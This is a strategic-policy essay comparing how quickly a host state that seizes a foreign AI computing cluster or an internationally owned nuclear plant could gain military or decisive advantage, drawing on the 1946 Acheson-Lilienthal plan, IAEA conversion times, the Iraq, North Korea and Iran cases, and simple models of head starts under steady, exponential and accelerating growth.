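# Time from seizure to decisive advantage: AI computing clusters compared with nuclear plants

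## The 1946 safeguard against seizure and the interval it relied on

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was an American proposal of 1946 to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. A United Nations agency would own the plants that make material for atomic bombs and spread them among countries so that no host gained an edge. Any host could still send in troops and seize the plants on its own soil. The planners argued that the other hosts could then seize theirs, and that they would have a year or more before the first country had enough bombs to matter in a war.

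AI now raises a similar problem. Companies create and run AI systems in very large computing centres, and some of these will be on foreign territory, where the host state could seize them. Other states would again have time to respond only if a seized centre took long enough to yield military power.

### The plan

Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee preparing an American position for talks at the United Nations. In January 1946 the committee handed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it developed the bomb. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which offered its scheme "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".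 It soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The Department of State published it on March 28 as a basis for discussion but did not adopt it as policy.

The consultants had started by rejecting inspection as the main safeguard. Producing nuclear power and making bombs involve the same processes for much of the way, so an inspector would have to judge how a plant's owner meant to use it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, recounts that the consultants also worried that national rivalry would put inspectors under more pressure than they could withstand, however great their technical skill.

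*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous operations itself. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, and own the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235 (the two bomb materials). It would also do the research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep medical and scientific work, small research reactors and some power reactors, under licence. The main advantage of ownership was that violations would be clear. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever they say the uranium is for.

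The consultants also wanted the charter to fix a "strategic balance" in the location of the Authority's plants and stockpiles. In 1946 the production plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States, and the consultants conceded that other nations had no protection except American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for its lessons about AI, explain that the balance was meant to ensure that a state that joined would not be exposed if the Authority, or the United Nations itself, later collapsed.

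### The argument against seizure

The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants. They wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. They argued from the assumption that a seizure would succeed.

When a government takes over an international reactor, everybody knows, and the act has no innocent explanation, whereas a country that opens a secret laboratory can deny it or explain it away. Barnard and colleagues thought that no sign of danger could be clearer. This mattered to them partly because they wanted signals simple and vivid enough to move public opinion.

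The other host countries have the same kinds of plants and materials inside their own borders. They can act alone or together, and they can start working toward atomic weapons as the seizer has. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the American position this way, saying that the danger signal would leave time to prepare for atomic warfare "if we take over the available facilities".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that "a year or more" would pass after a seizure before the seizer could make atomic weapons "in quantities sufficient to have an important influence on the outcome of war".

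That year depended partly on conditions the consultants meant to create. They wanted plants designed to pose as little danger as possible, small stockpiles, and stocks kept dilute or denatured where practicable. Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element, which makes it hard to use in a weapon until someone separates the two. Manhattan Project scientists warned within weeks against relying on denaturing alone. A seizer who found a large stock of pure bomb material next to the reactor would have needed less time, so the consultants wanted no such stock to build up.

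For a host that seizes working production plants, the plan's figure is a year or more, and the consultants put no upper limit on it. The same document gives longer figures for other cases, which are easy to mistake for this one. It estimates "some two or three years" for turning the denatured fuel of one licensed power reactor into a small number of weapons, and "many years" for a rival that has the theory but must still build a whole programme. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee took five years as the time a well-equipped nation might need to arm itself from scratch.

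The argument has a gap that the consultants did not spell out. If the other hosts take two months to react and all the plants are equally good, the seizer will have its bombs at the end of the twelfth month, two months before the others have theirs. Matching the seizure therefore can't be the whole safeguard, which also depends heavily on what else a nation can do with ten months of warning. The consultants wrote of "all possible measures of defense", which presumably included ordinary war.

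Bernard Baruch, the financier who took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, did not think balance was enough. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal that the United States could not accept, then abstained along with Poland in the final vote in December 1946, which amounted to a veto. A United Nations report of September 1947, quoted by Wu, still called for distributing plants to minimise the chance that seizure would give an aggressor a military advantage. The talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test. No country ever hosted one of the Authority's plants, so the estimate of "a year or more", though made by well-informed people, was never tested.

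### Terms, and two different thresholds

Both the nuclear case and the AI case need the same few terms:

- Seizure: a host state takes control, by force or decree, of a shared or foreign-owned facility on its territory.
- Counter-seizure: other states answer by taking over the comparable facilities on their own territory.
- Denial: other states disable, destroy or retake the seized facility, instead of matching it.
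- Conversion time: the time from seizure until the facility has yielded a stated military capability.
- Response time: the time other states need to detect a seizure, decide what to do and carry it out.
- Head start: the interval between the first seizure and the counter-seizure.
- Decisive advantage: a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

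A conversion time is meaningful only for a specified capability. The consultants chose a fairly modest one, enough bombs to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. Decisive advantage requires much more, and the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 shows roughly how much. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless judge that American forces, after demobilisation, were inadequate to defeat the Soviet Union, and they doubt that a preventive strike on the Soviet bomb programme would have worked. Wu likewise finds that the bomb had little influence on the shifts of power in those years.

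The American stock of bombs would have mattered greatly in a war, but it did not let the United States dictate to a large rival. This is imperfect evidence of what the bombs could have done, because Americans were tired of war and many officials did not want another one.

A fair comparison therefore has to use the same threshold for both technologies. AI will look slow if the consultants' year is compared with the time an AI cluster would need to deliver decisive advantage, and alarmingly fast if it is compared with the time an AI system needs to be of any use to an army. Neither comparison is very informative about the safeguard. The useful comparisons measure how long both technologies take to reach the 1946 threshold, and then how long both take to reach decisive advantage.

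The higher threshold may also work differently in the two cases. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. They see no obvious levelling-off for AI. If they are right, a lead in AI could keep gaining value beyond the point where a lead in nuclear weapons would stop doing so. But a ceiling may still exist, even if nobody can see it yet.

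### What a host would seize

Foreign hosting of AI clusters is already a policy question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the Gulf, where deals President Trump announced in May 2025 could put some of the most advanced clusters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Such sites contain specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, and fall under the host state's law. Brookings is mainly concerned about theft, sabotage, legal compulsion, physical attack and the host's growing leverage, and outright seizure is an extreme form of the same exposure.

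In training, an AI model's chips work through an enormous quantity of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, little by little until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it, whether to answer a question or to work through a long task, is called inference. Training and inference compete for the same equipment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic analysis of agreements to pause AI development, treats customer service and research as competing uses of one stock of computing power. A state that seized a cluster could probably shift it between training and inference.

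*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends guarding advanced AI chips the way governments guard enriched uranium. The comparison only partly holds for seizure, because uranium is used up in the bomb, while the chips that make and run a model can be reused. A cluster is therefore more like a nuclear plant than like the uranium.

Take first a cluster that holds no trained model. Its new owner has saved the time of building one, which is considerable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre, and about 4 months as the fastest completion of a frontier facility so far. A state with no cluster of its own would begin that far behind, which is the old reason for spreading the plants before any crisis. But the seizer still has to train something, and for that it needs data, software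 and people who know the work. (It could also load an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Its rivals could do the same.)

A cluster that holds the weights of a trained model resembles a reactor with a stock of pure plutonium beside it, because the slow step is already over. Conversion time shrinks to the time the seizer needs to get the model running and put it to military use. If the model is good enough at AI research, the seizer could also use it to develop a better one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that where such systems exist, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. Breakout time is the time a state would need to go from its permitted position to a forbidden capability. The paper gives this warning in a list of research questions, without an estimate.

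The 1946 safeguard does not transfer easily to AI clusters. The consultants could hope to run reactors without accumulating bomb material, but a cluster that serves users has to hold the weights it is running. But weights, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy, so an owner who loses a cluster may well have the same weights at home and could run them on other chips.

### The test

The 1946 safeguard carries over to AI if converting a seized cluster to the stated capability takes longer than the others take to respond. If conversion is faster, the seizer has the capability before anyone has reacted. The value of that head start then depends on whether a lead of days or weeks lets the seizer do something the others cannot undo.

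Gan applies a similar test to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Such an agreement holds only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. In Gan's example, each side needs at least about 6.9 months. The time available shrinks as the pause goes on, because both sides keep adding chips and a cheat could therefore advance faster. The figures come from a scenario with assumed payoffs, and the reason the time shrinks matters more here. A nuclear plant of a given design produces material at a fairly steady rate, while the conversion time of an AI cluster can fall from year to year, so an interval that looks safe when states sign an agreement may not last. However, a seizure happens in the open, which makes it easier to answer than the secret advance Gan considers.

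*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers chips that could enforce agreed rules, accepts that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable if a brief violation could win a decisive advantage before others responded. It adds that if verification were nearly instant, the violator might have to finish the decisive act within hours. This seems too optimistic when applied to seizure, because it counts the time needed to notice a violation and assumes that the other side can respond at once by dropping the agreement too. Governments that notice a seizure in the first hour still have to agree on what it means, choose between counter-seizure and denial, and carry out the choice.

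The evidence on these questions is uneven. The estimates for nuclear plants come from people who had just built them, and can be checked against a production record. Training times for AI models have been measured, and tests and actual use give some idea of what current models can do. Claims about what a seized cluster could achieve by doing its own AI research are forecasts, and claims about its effect on a nuclear-armed rival rest on strategic argument. The best available guides to response times are simulated crises and past seizures of other kinds of property, which resemble the seizure of an AI cluster only loosely.

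## How long a seized nuclear plant takes to yield bombs

Between March 1946 and April 1947, American officials and scientists published several estimates of how long a seized nuclear plant would take to yield bombs, ranging from "some months" to three years. The estimates differ mostly because each group made different assumptions about what a host country could seize on its territory, especially whether the bomb material would be denatured.

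### Denaturing and the early estimates

Denaturing uranium means diluting uranium-235, which can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs, with enough of the common isotope uranium-238, which cannot. The mixture still fuels a reactor but won't make an effective explosive. No ordinary chemical process can separate the two isotopes, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. To recover the uranium-235, a host would need an isotope separation plant, which sorts atoms by their slight difference in mass. In 1946 such plants were among the largest and most difficult industrial works in existence.

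*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on denaturing when it judged that countries could safely run some power reactors under licence. To get bombs from such a reactor, the host country would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive fission products from the fuel, separate the bomb material from its denaturant and build plants to make weapons. The report estimated that all of this would take two or three years.

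Some of the public believed denaturing gave more protection than the consultants had claimed. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, convened twelve of its scientists and engineers, whose comment on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the State Department released on April 9, 1946. The group thought that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If the plants already existed, bomb production could become significant after "some months". They wrote that unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be unwise to rely on denaturing to provide a delay of as much as a year.

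That warning matters a great deal for seizure, because some hosts would have had the Authority's separation plants on their soil. A host with a denatured stock and one of these plants would have been in the "some months" case, though the scientists didn't draw this conclusion in their statement. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of the Monsanto chemical company, had also been among the consultants. The shorter figure may be compatible with the consultants' "year or more", since production can become significant some time before a country has enough bombs to influence a war. But it suggests that the consultants assumed fairly favourable conditions.

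The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (printed in the *Army-Navy Journal*, April 1947) put the time from an illegal seizure to significant numbers of bombs at one year. "Significant" meant enough to provide an important military capability, which is roughly the consultants' threshold. The consultants treated a year as the minimum, but the War Department described approximately one year of preparation as the most anyone could expect from international control. It concluded that the United States should indefinitely keep the knowledge and industry needed to make bombs. The one-year estimate covered only bombs, and the War Department warned that a violator could scatter radioactive by-products of power plants with little or no notice.

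Neither group published its reasoning, and the War Department may have adopted the earlier figure. Both groups also drew on the same experience, the wartime programme. Their figures are better treated as one informed judgement than as independent estimates.

The idea of denaturing has lasted for uranium but not for plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, distinguishes material that can be used directly in a bomb from material that first needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. The IAEA puts uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 in the second, safer group, so diluting uranium still counts as protection. It puts plutonium in the first group unless at least 80% of it is the isotope plutonium-238, and plutonium from ordinary reactors contains far less than that. The consultants had expected some change of this kind, writing that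 the line between safe and dangerous activities would not stay fixed.

### The stages of production, and how long Hanford took

The history of the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, covers the whole period from a new reactor to exploded bombs. Workers began building its first reactor, B Reactor, in October 1943. They loaded fuel eleven months later and started the reactor on September 26, 1944, according to the Department of Energy (2020).

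Production starts with irradiation. Short uranium cylinders called slugs sat in about 2,000 aluminium tubes running through a block of graphite, where neutrons turned about one uranium atom in every 4,000 into plutonium, according to the Department of Energy's *T Plant, Chemical Separation Building*. Xenon produced by the fission also absorbed neutrons and stifled the reaction. Nobody had expected this, and OSTI's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through*, an official history, attributes a delay of several months to it. Operators discharged the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day.

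The slugs were by then far too radioactive to process, so they spent several weeks in storage before chemical separation. Chemists can extract plutonium from uranium without sorting isotopes because the two are different elements, but they have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. According to the Nuclear Museum, Los Alamos received its first plutonium on February 2, 1945. That was 39 days after the slugs left the reactor.

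Los Alamos then had to turn the plutonium into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that would squeeze it quickly and evenly enough to start the chain reaction. The laboratory tested its first plutonium device on July 16, 1945, and the United States dropped the second on Nagasaki on August 9. The laboratory had built a third by the end of August.

The first explosion therefore came 293 days after the reactor started, and it took about eleven months to reach three plutonium devices. In August 1944, before the reactor was running, Groves predicted that bombs powerful enough to make a difference in the war would be ready by August 1, 1945. According to OSTI, only the most optimistic people on the project would have made that forecast. The Hiroshima bomb was dropped five days after the predicted date. Groves's threshold was close to the one the consultants chose two years later. Their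 estimate of a "year or more" looks very much like Hanford's record, though they may have reached it another way.

In some respects, the seizer of a plant would be faster than that record suggests. It would take over a working reactor with partly irradiated fuel inside and more fuel cooling in storage, so it could skip most of the first four months. American output also climbed steeply in the first half of 1945, rising fivefold between April and May, and a mature plant would start from the high end of that curve. But the Americans had a weapons laboratory at work before the plutonium arrived, three reactors in operation by February 1945, and spending of $100 million a month on the project as a whole. A host whose foreign engineers had just gone home might have none of this. I can't estimate the net effect to better than about a factor of two, and there is no case of a real seizure that would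 settle it.

The uranium route replaces the reactor and chemical separation with enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Oak Ridge ran three kinds of enrichment plant in sequence, each feeding slightly richer uranium to the next, and produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The host then converts the enriched uranium to metal, shapes it and assembles the bomb, as in the plutonium route. With either route, the host also needs a way to deliver the bomb. The War Department considered a bomb of little value without one, which in 1947 meant a long-range heavy bomber or smuggling. A host with a modern air force or missiles already has much of what it needs for delivery, but it must still make the weapon small and sturdy enough to carry.

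### Conversion times by material

The IAEA publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency also calls these "conversion times", but they cover less than the full time from seizure to a military capability. It uses them to decide how often inspectors should check each material.

| Material at the start | Time to finished metal parts |
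|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides; unirradiated mixtures; scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235; thorium | 3–12 months |

The longest time in the table is about fifty times the shortest, and the difference depends entirely on which stages remain. A host that finds metal only has to shape it. One that finds spent fuel has to run a chemical separation plant first, and one that finds low-enriched uranium has to enrich it further or put it through a reactor.

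The agency's figures assume that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its processes with dummy materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The figures are therefore too short for an unprepared host, perhaps by a lot, but they may be about right for one that planned the seizure for years and secretly did the weapon work beforehand. Only the last row of the table is as long as the year the consultants gave.

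### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq planned something close to a seizure in 1990. It already owned the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, but inspectors checked the fuel regularly and Iraq had promised not to use it for weapons. After invading Kuwait that August, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* recounts.

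Iraq planned to let the inspectors make their routine visit in November, then divert the uranium, enrich part of it further and convert it to metal. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives the intended completion date as April 1991, about eight months after the invasion and five after the inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995) gives the same month and reports that Iraq was hurrying because it wanted a weapon to use against the American-led forces gathering in the Gulf.

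Iraq was ready to start recovering uranium from the fuel of one reactor when the coalition began bombing in January 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The programme had spent about five months on preparation, which left three months for the main recovery work, further enrichment, metal production and assembly. This schedule seems optimistic. Some of the fuel had been in a reactor, which made its uranium hard to extract quickly. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says only that Iraq would have finished one or two weapons no sooner than 1991. Iraq's dates are good evidence of what its planners thought possible, but weaker evidence of what they could have done.

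North Korea went further. It had a small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which international inspectors had monitored under a 1994 agreement with the United States. At the end of 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods by mid-2003. It tested its first nuclear device on October 9, 2006.

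North Korea's chemical separation took about six months, somewhat longer than the IAEA's range for irradiated fuel, which is unsurprising for a plant that had stood idle. The 45 months between the expulsion of inspectors and the test are weak evidence of conversion time, because a government can hold a finished device for years before testing it. North Korea may also have had some plutonium from before 1994, so outsiders can't date its first usable weapon with any confidence.

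### Iran and the one-year target

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it broke the deal. They wanted this interval for much the same reason as the consultants of 1946. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later explained that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes his explanation, along with a State Department official's remark that the figure also helped sell the deal politically.

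The deal achieved the one-year timeline by limiting both Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to 3.67% uranium-235. This contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's whole permitted stock held less than a third of that, so Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to get the rest.

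Starting from natural uranium is slow because most of the enrichment work comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to 26 at 3.67% enrichment, 4 at 20%, about two-thirds at 60%, and about one-ninth at the 90% typical of weapons. Counting atoms is only a rough guide to the enrichment work required, but it shows why a stock at 60% is much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the percentage.

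The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. By June 2021, Iran could conceivably produce a weapon's worth of material in a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Colin Kahl, then the third-ranking official in the Defense Department, told lawmakers that the time needed had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days, The Express Tribune reported. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than one week.

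The interval shrank by a factor of about fifty during those years without any seizure, as Iran installed more and better centrifuges and stockpiled more highly enriched uranium. Returning to the deal would not have restored all of the lost time. State Department officials expected the interval to be less than a year even under the old limits, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

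Another weakness of the one-year target was its assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, when American officials had long thought it was more likely to use secret ones. This matters less when a host seizes an international plant, because the seizure is inherently public, but the host could still feed the seized material into a secret plant.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium for a bomb and build it in around three to six months. Afterwards, according to the Reuters journalists Slattery, Landay and Banco, they estimated about nine months to a year, and the estimate was the same in May 2026, after two months of a second war. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be running, but Iran's uranium appeared to have survived.

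The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) gives that stock as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60% it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure, which fits the agency's warning of as many as ten bombs. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify where the uranium was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it holds any nuclear material. American intelligence said in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The estimate of nine months to a year may still be right, but outsiders lack the information to check it.

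### One bomb, a working weapon and an arsenal

Much of the disagreement about these timelines comes from using different end points. Before June 2025, American intelligence expected Iran to need one to two weeks to make the material for one bomb and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* traces the gap to different assumptions about the weapon. A crude device might be enough for a test or a threat, but a missile warhead has to be compact and survive the flight.

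Weapon design can also go on while a plant is still making material. In 2015 American intelligence estimated that Iran needed a year to make the material and a year to finish the weapon work, but only about one year in total because it could do both at once. By 2025 Iran needed only a week to make the material, so the weapon work determined the total time.

An arsenal can take much longer to build than a first bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that in 1990 American analysts thought a crash programme might give Iraq one crude device within a year, but that the country would need 5 to 10 years before it could make others. They had underestimated the Iraqi programme. The Washington Institute later thought it would probably have yielded a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, which is still several years after the crash programme's target.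 Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb or two, but no working plant to make much more. Iran, before the strikes, had enough material for several weapons beyond its first, so an arsenal could have followed within months of the first working weapon.

A simple formula captures this. Suppose each bomb needs *m* kilograms of material, the host finds a usable stock of *S* kilograms, and the plant makes *r* kilograms a month. Suppose also that it takes *L* months to turn the last of the material into finished weapons, and that the design work is done by then. The time to *N* bombs is then roughly

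*T* = *L* + (*N* × *m* − *S*) / *r*

as long as the stock is too small for all *N* bombs. If the stock is large enough, *T* is just *L*. Take a plant that makes one bomb's worth of material a month, a lag of three months, and a goal of ten bombs (all invented numbers). With an empty store the host needs 13 months. With eight bombs' worth in the store it needs five, and with ten it needs three.

The consultants' rules about small and dilute stocks were meant to keep *S* near zero. They could not have reduced it to zero, because a running reactor always has some plutonium in its fuel. The IAEA estimates that a prepared host could extract this plutonium in one to three months. The first few bombs would therefore probably have come well before the end of the year, and the one-year figure depended on the rest having to wait for new production.

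The estimates and cases suggest that a host that seized working plants containing little usable material could plausibly take a year to build enough bombs to matter in a war. They don't support a more exact figure, because the estimates share one origin, Iraq never finished a bomb, and North Korea's dates are so imprecise. There is stronger evidence that a host would need much less time if it found a large stock of nearly finished material, because that evidence rests on the physics of enrichment and separation as well as on judgement. An authority that wanted a full year's warning would have had to monitor the stocks in every host country continuously, since a host could use up most of that year by letting material accumulate before it sent in troops.

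## What a head start is worth in theory

Even if a rival responds by seizing an equally good facility, the first seizer stays ahead by the length of its head start, whether the facilities are AI clusters or nuclear plants. The value of a two-week head start can vary greatly with how fast capability is growing at the time.

In a simple model, the host seizes its facility on day 0 and its rival responds by seizing an equal one on day *d*. The rival's capability on any later day therefore equals the host's *d* days earlier. The model's numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of real growth rates or response times.

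### Steady, exponential and accelerating growth

After the initial delay for processing and assembly, a mature nuclear plant produces bombs at a roughly steady rate, *r* a day. The seizer is the only one with bombs for *d* days, and from then on it leads by about *r* × *d* bombs. At one bomb a month and a head start of 14 days, the lead is about half a bomb. Since bombs come whole, the seizer is one bomb ahead for 14 days of each month and level for the other 16. The lead also matters less as stocks grow, since one extra bomb makes much less difference at 24 to 23 than at one to nothing.

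AI capability might instead grow exponentially, doubling every *D* days. The seizer's capability is then 2^(*d*/*D*) times its rival's. With a 14-day head start, this ratio is about 1.05 if capability doubles every six months and 2 if it doubles every two weeks. The ratio stays the same after the counter-seizure, although the absolute gap widens as both sides grow.

Growth could also accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. This might happen if AI systems did the research that improves them, and better systems did it faster. A simple formula for such growth is

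*C* = *C*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *C*₀ is the capability on day 0 and *T* is the day on which the formula reaches infinity. With *T* = 360, capability doubles in the first 180 days, again in the next 90, and again in the next 45. The ratio between seizer and rival on day *t* is

(*T* − *t* + *d*) / (*T* − *t*)

which for a 14-day head start is about 1.08 on day 180 and 2 on day 346.

The delay matters little at first because capability depends on the time left until day *T*. On day 180 the seizer has 180 days left and the rival has 194, which is nearly the same. On day 346 the seizer has 14 days left and the rival has 28. The rival is still 14 days behind, but the seizer's capability doubled in those 14 days, so the rival now has half the seizer's capability.

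| Growth path | 14-day head start | 60-day head start | 180-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, one bomb a month | 0.5 bombs ahead | 2 bombs ahead | 6 bombs ahead |
| Exponential, doubling every six months | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Exponential, doubling every two weeks | 2 times | 20 times | 7,400 times |
| Accelerating, on day 180 | 1.08 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Accelerating, on day 346 | 2 times | 5.3 times | 14 times |

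No real system would follow the accelerating curve to the end, because a seized cluster has a fixed number of chips, experiments take time to run, and software can presumably get only so good on given hardware. Suppose growth follows the formula until capability reaches 10 times its starting level and then stops. The seizer reaches that ceiling on day 324, when it is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and the rival catches up on day 338. With a ceiling of 100 times the starting level, the lead peaks on day 356, when the seizer is about 4.9 times as capable, and the rival catches up 14 days later. A higher ceiling makes the peak lead much larger, but the seizer still has only about two weeks to use it.

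### Smaller clusters and missing weights

Equal facilities are a generous assumption, since AI clusters could easily differ in size by a factor of two or more.

With bombs, a plant's output soon matters more than a delay in seizing it. If the rival's plant is half as productive, the seizer will have 12 bombs after a year of production and the rival will have fewer than 6. Even if the rival had seized its plant immediately, it would have only 6.

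With AI, the effect depends on what the extra chips do. If a half-size cluster runs half as many copies of an equally good model, the rival has half the capability it would otherwise have, and the ratio of the seizer's capability to the rival's doesn't grow further. If a smaller cluster also improves its models more slowly, the ratio keeps growing. For example, if the seizer's capability doubles every 6 months, the rival's doubles every 12, and the rival starts 14 days late, the seizer will be about twice as capable after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. The ratio grows even faster on the accelerating path. If the rival's *T* is 720 days instead of 360, the ratio on day 346 is about 14 instead of 2.

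Lacking comparable weights has the same effect as a longer delay. A rival that takes over a cluster within 14 days but needs another 166 days to train an equally good model is effectively 180 days behind a seizer that found the weights in place, so the right-hand column of the table applies. If growth is exponential, a rival with an older model half as capable is behind by one extra doubling time, which could be six months or two weeks. Faster growth shortens the time needed to make up for an older model, but it also increases the disadvantage from any fixed delay.

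The inequality can also favour the rival. In the model, the rival's facility does nothing until day *d*, but a real cluster would keep working for its owner throughout. A country that lost one foreign cluster but kept several larger ones at home, along with a copy of the weights, might never fall behind.

### Thresholds and the first few bombs

So far, the value of a head start has depended on how much more capable it makes the seizer than its rival. This would change if some level of capability were enough for a state to disable its rival. On any of the growth paths, the seizer reaches that level *d* days before the rival would. If it attacks immediately and finishes in less than *d* days, the rival never gets there. With a 14-day head start and a three-day attack, the seizer finishes 11 days before the rival would have reached that level, even if it is only 1.05 times as capable as the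 rival.

In that situation, counter-seizure gives little protection unless it is almost immediate. The growth path still determines when the seizer crosses the threshold, and so how long the others have for denial, which might be months if growth is slow.

A different sort of threshold is more forgiving. Perhaps an attack works only for a state at least twice as capable as its target, because a nearly equal defender can find the same weaknesses and repair them. A 14-day head start would then never be enough if capability doubled every six months. It would be enough immediately after the first 14 days if capability doubled every two weeks, and from day 346 on the accelerating path. (Whether any such attack could overcome nuclear deterrence is a separate question, and one that the arithmetic can't answer.)

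In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling asks what would happen if a major war threatened a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. Governments would still have the knowledge, the people and perhaps some hidden material. Schelling therefore thought the right question was how many weapons a government could produce by what date, not whether it "has" the bomb. Switzerland, similarly, has hardly any standing army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, whereas India, having already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less.

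In a crisis, each government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding, and would hurry. Schelling suggested that the first to finish might bomb its enemy's weapon-making facilities while it kept building bombs, and demand surrender. It might instead threaten nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rearming and let in inspectors or saboteurs, or it might strike at the enemy's leadership. He concluded that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

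If this is right, the steady path is much less comforting than it looks, because a lead of half a bomb gives the seizer 14 days with one bomb while the rival has none. Schelling expected intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to give the highest priority to finding their enemies' bomb-making sites. Under the 1946 plan, they could have skipped much of this work, since everyone would have known where the Authority's plants were.

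Alex Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objected that Schelling overestimated the importance of a handful of bombs. Drawing on the work of Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Atlanta burned and Richmond fell, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and faced defeat. Small numbers of nuclear weapons are not especially good at defeating armies. Bollfrass also expected governments to weigh the downsides before rearming, and expected a disarmed world to have arrangements for responding quickly to a violation with conventional forces.

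This is a reasonable argument against coercion by threatening cities. It is a weaker argument against attacking the rival's own bomb plants, which are few, fixed and hard to replace. The seizer would need to deliver its first bombs accurately, and one or two might not be enough if the rival had several plants or had already moved material elsewhere. Still, a few bombs could plausibly decide a race to build more without deciding the war, so the consultants' threshold, enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war, may have been too high for judging whether counter-seizure could work.

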